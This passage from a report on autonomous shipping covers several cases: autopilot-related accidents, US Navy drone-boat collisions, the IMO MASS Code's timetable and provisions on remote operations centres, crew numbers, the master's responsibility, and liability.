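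The twelve factors do not include the design of the controls, whereas the *Royal Majesty* investigation counted poor design among that accident's probable causes. The court's findings explain why this crew was poorly prepared, but even a well-trained officer may occasionally forget a switch. If someone commands the ship to go astern while the autopilot holds the thrusters ahead, the bridge could display a prominent message that the autopilot is still engaged. It could also disengage the autopilot when someone moves the controls hard over, though an accidental knock might then disengage it too.

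Supervising several ships would make this mistake easier to make. If the navigator steers one ship by hand and then switches to the *Sula*, which is still on autopilot, the controls look the same but behave differently. The operators who tested the research ferry for Christensen and colleagues wanted the screen to show at all times who or what was in control. The *Manawanui* incident is a strong reason to give them this.

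### Drone boats that stalled and sped up

Two accidents in US Navy tests in 2025 involved vessels much more like the autonomous ships covered by the MASS Code, though they were small, fast military boats. In July, the navy was testing drone boats off California when one stalled. While officials worked on a software fault, a second drone boat hit the first from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported in August. The boats came from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies.

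The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of one boat drifting as the other approaches from starboard at high speed. According to the article, this was apparently the first high-profile accidental collision between two drone vessels.

In the other accident, a few weeks earlier, a BlackSea drone boat unexpectedly sped up while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain declined medical attention, according to Newswav's *The US Navy is spending millions on testing new drone technology*.

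Newswav attributes both accidents to software problems and human error. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) also mentions communication failures and a need for better coordination between the boats' own systems and external software. All these accounts are based on Reuters reporting, which relied on videos and people familiar with the programme, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They do not establish who gave which command, what the operators could see on their screens, or whether either boat should have detected the danger by itself. The "human error" could range from a mistaken order to a badly planned test.

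The physical events are clearer than their causes, and they matter for merchant ships too. Many people would expect a faulty vessel to stop, as the stalled boat did, but stopping was safe only as long as everything nearby kept clear. A company that chooses "hold position" as a fallback therefore has to consider how other vessels, including its own, will learn that the ship has stopped.

The operators would also have had little time. At 30 knots, a boat reaches a stalled boat 300 metres ahead in about 20 seconds, as little time as in the harder condition of the Trondheim ferry experiment. If the operators are busy repairing the stalled boat's software, they may not look at the moving boat in time. Either the moving boat's collision avoidance system would have to work without them, or someone would have to stop all the other boats before starting the repair.

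The towing accident raises a different problem, which is that people near an idle vessel tend to assume it will stay idle. On an autonomous ship, a command from shore could injure someone the operator cannot see, such as a dockworker handling the mooring lines, a visiting technician or a member of a tug's crew. One precaution would be a switch on the vessel that physically disconnects the propulsion and that only the person working there can reset. The vessel would then stay still whether the unwanted command came from faulty software or from an operator who had selected the wrong boat.

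### Collisions without advanced automation

Ships with ordinary crews also have accidents that automation might have prevented. In 2025 the *Solong* ran into the anchored *Stena Immaculate*. MarineLink mentions this collision alongside one between the *Scot Explorer* and the *Happy Falcon* and a fatal one between the *Verity* and the *Polesie*. It argues that shipping has to rethink what human watchkeepers do.

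The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch came to a similar view in its July 2025 annual report. According to MarineLink's summary, significant collisions between merchant vessels show no sign of becoming less frequent. The investigators call people poor monitors who can also be reluctant to use functions that would warn them.

This is a general judgement about watchkeeping and does not establish the cause of any one collision, but it does suggest where software could help. Suppose the officer on a conventional ship falls asleep while the autopilot holds a course towards an anchored tanker. If the ship is making 12 knots and its radar detects the tanker six miles away, there is half an hour to prevent a collision. The tanker is one of the easiest obstacles for software to find because it is large and stationary and reflects radar well. An alarm could wake the officer, and if nobody responded,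 the system could call the master or turn the ship.

An alarm alone might achieve less than this example implies. Dozens of ships may lie at anchor near a busy port, and an officer who is awake could find repeated warnings about them so annoying that they turn the function off. The investigators describe this reluctance to use it. A system that steers the ship when nobody answers does not need the officer to wake up, but it could also turn needlessly in front of another ship.

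The same software would not have prevented the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, even if it had avoided other vessels perfectly. The autopilot was following a route that looked clear on the chart, but the ship was 17 miles west of the position the autopilot was using, and there was a shoal in its path. To prevent the grounding, the software would have had to detect that the depth or the radar picture did not match the chart.

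International rules require automation to perform at least as well as people, but Kalevi Tervo of ABB told MarineLink that the two are so different that comparing them on a single function is meaningless. An electronic lookout may work as well after hours of empty sea as it did at the start, but still miss the significance of a red light in the wrong place. A full comparison would therefore include both the accidents that automation could have prevented and those that attentive crews prevent, which leave no investigation reports.

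The remarks about poor monitors can also support opposite conclusions about automation. If boredom makes officers unreliable, software should take over more of the watch. But the person supervising that software from shore is also a monitor, so moving the watch ashore does not by itself solve the problem of boredom.

### Which link failed

The table compares the incidents and adds, in the last row, the invented case of the sleeping officer.

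| Case | What the automation was doing | What the people did | Failed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Royal Majesty* | Steering by estimated positions as if they came from satellites | Trusted the position and left the depth alarm at zero | Silent failure, followed by wrong human input |
| *Manawanui* | Holding the course as set | Tried to steer without switching off the autopilot | Mode confusion |
| Drone boat collision | One boat had stalled and the other was moving at speed | Worked on a software fault | Unclear; reports mention software and human error |
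| Capsized support boat | The towed drone boat sped up | Towed it with a crewed boat | Unclear; reports mention software and human error |
| Sleeping officer | Holding the course as set | Nobody was watching | Absent watch |

The categories overlap. The officers on the *Royal Majesty* were also confused about a mode, since they didn't know that the GPS receiver had changed from satellites to dead reckoning. The receiver had changed mode by itself, whereas the confusion on the *Manawanui* arose because a person failed to change the mode.

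This affects which remedy would work. A loud alarm in the first hour would probably have prevented the *Royal Majesty* from grounding. On the *Manawanui*, the electronic chart system started sounding an alarm two minutes and 39 seconds before the ship hit the reef, and nobody can be heard commenting on it. The officers already knew they were in danger, but they needed to know why the ship was not turning, and they could not have learned that from another alarm.

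Most of the failures also began long before the final hour. According to Aarset's *Book Review* (2026), *Safety by Design*, a book by Norwegian researchers, argues that serious incidents often occur when technology, organizations and working methods do not fit together. In the *Royal Majesty* case, for example, two manufacturers made different assumptions, an installer left out an alarm and a company did not train its officers properly. But the claim could cover almost any accident, so it doesn't help a company decide what to fix first.

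None of these incidents involved an autonomous merchant ship, and the record of such ships is too small to yield an accident rate. Massterly's three cargo ships still had people on board in 2026, so their record would not show how safe they are without a crew. Suppose three uncrewed cargo ships sailed for two years without a serious accident. At 95% confidence, their true rate could be as high as one serious accident per ship every two years. Showing that the rate was below one per 100 ship-years would take about 300 ship-years without a serious accident. Three ships would need a century to sail that much, and a fleet of 100 would need three years.

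## Who is responsible and how crew numbers are approved

Governments have to approve or reject uncrewed cargo ships before anyone has a record of operating them. The MASS Code gives governments a common procedure for doing so but sets no maximum number of ships per operator. A company that wants one person to supervise several ships has to propose the number itself and convince the authorities that it is safe.

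### Status and timetable

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. Governments can still choose not to apply it, and its provisions use "should" where a binding rule would use "shall". According to IMO (2026), autonomous ships must comply with SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea. The Code supplements SOLAS and other rules that assume a crew is on board.

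The Code covers cargo ships but not warships or high-speed cargo craft. *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) reports that IMO will consider passenger ships once it has more experience. The Code would therefore not cover the Trondheim ferry or the *Manawanui*. IMO also invites governments to apply the Code, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships under 500 gross tonnage, which would include small survey vessels.

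The adopted text of the Code does not contain the older scale of four levels of autonomy, although Morgan and Schuler (2026) write in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* that it does. Nobody can therefore use a ship's level to look up how many people it needs.

| Date | Planned or completed step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | The non-mandatory Code takes effect |
| December 2026 | A working group resumes work on the framework for an experience-building phase |
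| 2028 | IMO starts to develop the mandatory Code |
| By 1 July 2030 | IMO adopts the mandatory Code |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory Code enters into force |

In the experience-building phase, governments and companies are to report how the Code works in practice. The committee agreed in May to hold this phase but left its framework for later. IMO scheduled work on the framework for the December session and has not yet reported that the phase has begun.

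Until a framework exists, companies have no common form for reporting how many ships each operator supervised or how long a ship waited for help. Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, and its MEGURI 2040 trials, with four vessels and two remote operations centres, could supply some of the data.

The timetable for the mandatory Code may slip. The industry association One Sea asked for strict deadlines, but the committee noted the view that the 2030 date should not take precedence over the quality of the rules. IMO's road map allows the Code to enter into force later if it is not mature enough.

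### Which government decides

A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, approves the ship and its remote operations centre. It can delegate the surveys and certificates to a recognized organization, such as a classification society. For tests, it can issue a provisional certificate limited to a certain period and area.

Flag state approval may not be enough for a ship to enter another country's waters. In the debate IMO summarizes, one state insisted on its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. British regulators accepted the Norwegian certificate of *Reach Remote 1*, but another country might not.

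Some delegations pointed out that many developing countries have few technical experts to oversee autonomous ships. Without a common maximum number of ships per operator, one flag state might allow six while another allows only two, and companies could choose where to register based on the limit.

### The provisions that affect crew numbers

Each of these provisions settles part of the question.

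| Paragraph | Provision | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 14.2.1.14 | A ship has only one master at any given time | How many ships one master may have |
| 14.2.1.12 | The master is on board if crew or other persons are | Whether this applies to visitors and rescued people |
| 5.9.4 | A centre with several ships has a manning document for each ship and an approved plan for all of them | Whether one person can fill the same role for several ships |
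| 6.4.2 | Adding a second ship may require a review of the approval | When a review is necessary |

The rule of one master per ship prevents two people from giving conflicting orders. It does not limit how many ships one person can command, so it would allow one person to command six.

A minimum safe manning document lists the smallest crew a ship may sail with and the qualifications they need. Suppose a centre runs the *Sula* and two sister ships, and each ship's document lists a master, a navigator and an engineer, making nine roles in total. The company might want to fill them with three people, each covering all three ships, or with five, so that each ship has its own navigator.

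The plan for the whole centre, which IMO calls a master plan, is the natural place to settle this. It covers watchkeeping and other tasks, and every government that issued one of the manning documents has to approve it. If the three ships fly three different flags, the strictest government can block the arrangement for all of them.

The review under paragraph 6.4.2 matters because an operator with one ship can always respond to it at once, while an operator with two may be busy with one when the other calls. In the earlier example, where each ship needs help one twelfth of the time, this happens in 8% of calls. IMO gives the step from one ship to two as its example, but going from six ships to seven also makes waits more likely. It raises the chance that another ship already needs help from 35% to 41%.

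The annexes and certificate forms contain no general maximum either, but they have two places where a government can set one for a particular centre. The first is the task allocation summary, which describes how people and machines divide the work and should allow the authorities to assess the operators' expected workload. The second is the record attached to the centre's certificate, which has space for operational limits, including the number of control stations and limits related to the human element. A government could write "no more than three ships per navigator" there, for example.

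The Code does not set a maximum workload. One government could base a limit on the finding that performance drops when operators are busy more than 70% of the time, but another could choose a different threshold. A workload figure also does not show whether operators stay alert when they have little to do. On alertness, IMO states only that watchkeeping duties should be designed to keep people attentive.

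### When someone is on board

The master must be on board whenever anyone else is, and this rule greatly reduces the savings. If three ships each carry one technician, each also needs its own master on board, for a total of six people. Four would be enough if one master ashore could command all three ships. One person can therefore command several ships only if nobody is on board any of them, or if only one has people on board and the master sails on that ship and commands the others from there. The Code does not address this second arrangement.

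Taken literally, the rule also covers people who are on board only briefly. It refers to "crew or persons on board", and the Code's definition of third parties mentions pilots, people on board for maintenance and people in distress. The company can send a master along when a technician visits the *Sula* in port, but not when a swimmer climbs aboard in open water.

But IMO probably didn't mean to bar uncrewed ships from rescuing people, because the requirement that rescued people can talk to the remote operations centre would hardly be necessary if the master were with them. The mandatory version could make this clear by exempting emergencies and saying which visitors count.

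### When one ship takes all of the master's attention

Under paragraph 8.7.2, the people responsible for managing a ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" its autonomous functions. Under paragraph 13.4.3, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control in an emergency and keep it until the emergency is over. Both provisions are easy to follow when the same people supervise one ship, but when they supervise several, taking control of one in an emergency can make it impossible for them to take over the others.

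Suppose a master ashore commands six ships and a fire breaks out on one of them. The master has to decide whether to flood a compartment with gas, where to take the ship and whom to call for help. This could take hours, during which the other five ships still need a master.

One solution is for the navigators to keep watching the other ships while the master remains responsible for them, as on a conventional ship when the master is asleep at night. But the officer on a conventional ship can wake the master, while a master who is fighting a fire on the *Sula* may not be free to help a second ship that has lost its steering.

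The Code allows another master to take command of the five ships instead, but that master would first have to get to know each ship and its situation. If this takes five minutes per ship, the new master takes command of the last one after 25 minutes. A reserve master who already knew the ships and had been following their voyages could take over much sooner.

The company could also make the master's availability a condition of each ship's operational envelope. Because the fire would occupy the master, the other five ships would then enter fallback states even though nothing was wrong with them, and they might block a busy channel.

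The Code does not prescribe any of these solutions. IMO's committee discussed delegation of the master's tasks and concluded that delegation did not need separate provisions at this stage. The company therefore has to address it in its plan. It cannot plan only for routine operations, because manning decisions should also take account of fallback states and emergencies.

Whether an operator may supervise several ships depends largely on how governments read paragraph 8.7.2. If it applies to each person, supervising several ships would almost always break the rule eventually, because an operator who is helping one ship is not prepared to take over another. If it applies to the team, the centre needs enough free people to take over any ship in time. The second reading fits better with the provisions for centres that run several ships, but it is still demanding. In the earlier fog example, a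 centre would need six operators to reach twelve ships within 15 minutes.

Several masters could share one reserve master, which would lower the cost of covering such rare events. If each of a master's six ships has an emergency once every two years and each emergency lasts six hours, emergencies occupy the master for 18 hours a year, or 0.2% of the time. With 24 ships under four masters, one reserve would be enough unless two emergencies happened at once, as they might in a storm.

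### What an applicant has to show

An applicant has to show that the ship will be as safe as a conventional one. IMO divides the process into preliminary design, preliminary approval, testing, final approval and operation, though some steps can overlap.

The company that owns the *Sula* would begin with a concept of operations, a document that describes what the ship does, where it sails, which functions are autonomous and what people do on board and ashore. It also gives the limits of the operation. For instance, IMO suggests limiting how many other ships can be within six nautical miles, and leaves the company to propose the number.

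The *risk assessment* then examines what could go wrong and what would prevent harm. It should cover not only single failures but also foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. For example, a power cut on the *Sula* could disable its radar and its thrusters. This provision concerns the systems of one ship and does not mention events, such as fog, that affect several ships, so a company that wants to share operators between ships should add those events itself.

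The tests should include wrong and unexpected inputs, system failures and fallback states. Simulation can cover some of this but should not replace full-scale tests. Remote operators should take part in realistic scenarios before the ship receives its certificate. While the company is still testing a system, it should use extra safeguards, such as operating the ship differently from how it will finally run. For example, the *Sula* might sail with a crew on board for the first few months.

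Testing how operators cope with several ships is harder. A company could have all its ships send a false call for help within the same minute and measure how long each one waits for a response. This would be safe in open water with crews on board. The navigators should not know when the test is, or they will be more alert than usual.

*Operators* need at least the qualifications that STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, requires for their role. They also need training in remote operations, familiarization with every ship they are assigned to, and drills. The details are still missing because IMO's committee chose to start with general provisions, write guidance during the experience-building phase and set binding standards later.

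Governments may also count work in a remote operations centre as sea service when an officer renews a certificate. This would make shore jobs more attractive, since officers could stay qualified without returning to sea. However, they could then renew their certificates for years without handling a ship from the bridge, and the loss of practice that Bainbridge described might go unnoticed.

After approval, surveyors inspect the ship and the centre every year. Major changes, such as a software update that could affect a system's stability, may require an additional survey. If the company changes the concept of operations, it should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment.

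### What a remote centre adds to the safety case

In a doctoral thesis at the University of York, Twomey (2025) argues that autonomous shipping needs a safety case more than a list of rules to comply with. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Twomey wants it to cover all parts of the system, which may be spread over several countries. The Code partly takes this approach, since it sets goals and lets the applicant show how the ship meets them.

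Remote operations centres are hard to fit into such an argument because their legal position is unsettled. BOAUT, a Swansea University project described in the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Remote control centres in autonomous shipping*, studied the centres' status in UK waters, their potential liability and the difficulties of regulating them. If the law treats a centre as part of the ship, the shipowner may have to answer for its staff and equipment. If the centre is a separate business, someone has to decide what evidence it must supply and who checks it.

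The Code allows both arrangements. A separate company can run the centre under its own safety management system, and the centre's certificate should show how that system relates to the shipowner's. The Code also lets governments treat the centre as a location directly associated with the bridge or as part of the engine room, so that watchkeeping rules can apply there. One delegation thought it was too early to decide this because so few centres had operated.

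A centre can use its records of calls for help and overrides as evidence that people will notice a problem and act in time. A company that supervised one ship for a year could use those records to argue for supervising a second ship, but not a sixth, because they would contain no cases in which five other ships needed help.

The safety case also has to show that the operator is an independent safeguard. Suppose the *Sula*'s navigation system makes a dangerous error in 10 of 10,000 encounters and operators correct 90% of these errors, leaving one. If half of the errors come from a fault that also cuts the link to shore, operators can correct at most five. At the same success rate, between five and six errors would remain, more than five times the number claimed in the safety case.

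### The US rule for small drones

Aviation has a simpler alternative. Under section 107.35 of the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules, one person may not act as remote pilot of more than one small drone at a time. The agency can waive this limit if it finds the operation is safe.

In both cases, the applicant has to justify a higher number, but only the drone rule sets a default of one when there is no good evidence. A similar default for ships would prevent a company from starting with six and leaving the authorities to prove that this is too many. It would also fit the simulator results, in which difficulties already appeared between one ship and three.

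But the same number would apply to very different work, since engineers usually have longer to respond than navigators. A default of one ship would therefore make most sense for navigators and masters, with exceptions for waters and functions where a company has shown that supervising more ships is safe. The drone rule was also written for small aircraft that normally stay within the pilot's sight, so it is a useful model for the procedure but not evidence about the right number of ships.

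### Should a human master be responsible?

Under the Code, the master is always responsible for the ship's safe operation, whatever the software does. IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez said the Code keeps "safety, accountability and the human element" at the core of shipping.

The main argument for having a human master is that somebody must be able to give orders and take responsibility for them. When a ship drifts towards a reef, the coastguard needs to know whom to call. International rules also place duties on the master personally, such as helping people in distress. Without a human master, the company could blame a collision on software, which nobody can question in court or strip of a licence. A master who could lose their own certificate also has a reason to refuse an unsafe voyage.

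Critics can reply that this blames a person who had little real control. The master of six ships did not write the software, may not have chosen how many ships to command, and may have been dealing with another ship when the alert came. Even if a takeover was possible in principle, four minutes may not have been enough time for it. Naming a responsible person could also make the system less safe if the company then sees less reason to fix a poor display or hire another operator.

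Earlier accidents support both sides. The *Royal Majesty* had officers on the bridge who could be blamed, but investigators also faulted the company and the equipment's design. The *Manawanui* inquiry, by contrast, left the design of the controls out of its findings on the causes.

The disagreement is partly about what the master can refuse. IMO wants companies to maintain the master's overriding authority, which means nobody in the company may overrule the master's decisions on safety. On a conventional ship, this lets the master wait out a storm even if the cargo will be late. It is less clear whether a master ashore could refuse to supervise a sixth ship, or hand one back during a difficult watch. Holding masters responsible would be fairer if companies gave them this right in writing and provided someone else to take over the ship.

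It would also be fairer if investigators could see what the master was dealing with. Under the Code, systems should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the ship's operation and the software's decisions. But if investigators look only at the *Sula*'s data after a collision, they might see that the master had four minutes to respond and did nothing for three of them. They would need another ship's data to see that the master spent those three minutes dealing with a fire there. The centre should therefore record the operator's whole workload alongside each ship's data.

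Under the Code, both the master and those who develop, deploy or operate the software have duties. The latter should have procedures that make them accountable for the software's performance, and it should be possible to trace the software back to them. These provisions could help show that a supplier or a company caused an accident, but they do not specify how to divide the blame.

### Who pays for the damage

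Being responsible for a ship's safe operation is different from being liable, which means having to pay for damage. Schuler reports that an earlier IMO review left three issues unresolved: the master's legal role, the responsibilities of remote operators, and liability for decisions by autonomous systems. The Code now partly resolves the first two by allowing a master to be ashore and setting qualifications for operators, but it leaves the third unresolved.

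According to IMO, one state in the May debate wanted the preamble to stress liability, including possible *strict liability* for ships with higher levels of autonomy. Under strict liability, the injured party does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The preamble the committee adopted does not mention liability.

The choice between negligence and strict liability could make a large difference. Suppose the *Sula* sinks a fishing boat after a software update made its cameras worse at recognizing wooden hulls. If the fishermen have to prove negligence, they may need to find out whether the supplier tested the update badly, the company installed it too soon or the master should have noticed the boat. Under strict liability, the shipowner could have to pay them and then try to recover the money from the others.

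Under strict liability, compensating the fishermen would depend less on blaming the master, though the master could still face prosecution or lose a certificate. If it applied only to autonomous ships, it might also discourage owners from using autonomous systems that are safer than a tired crew. IMO's Legal Committee has its own road map for work on autonomous ships, so compensation rules may develop separately from the rules on how many people must be on watch.
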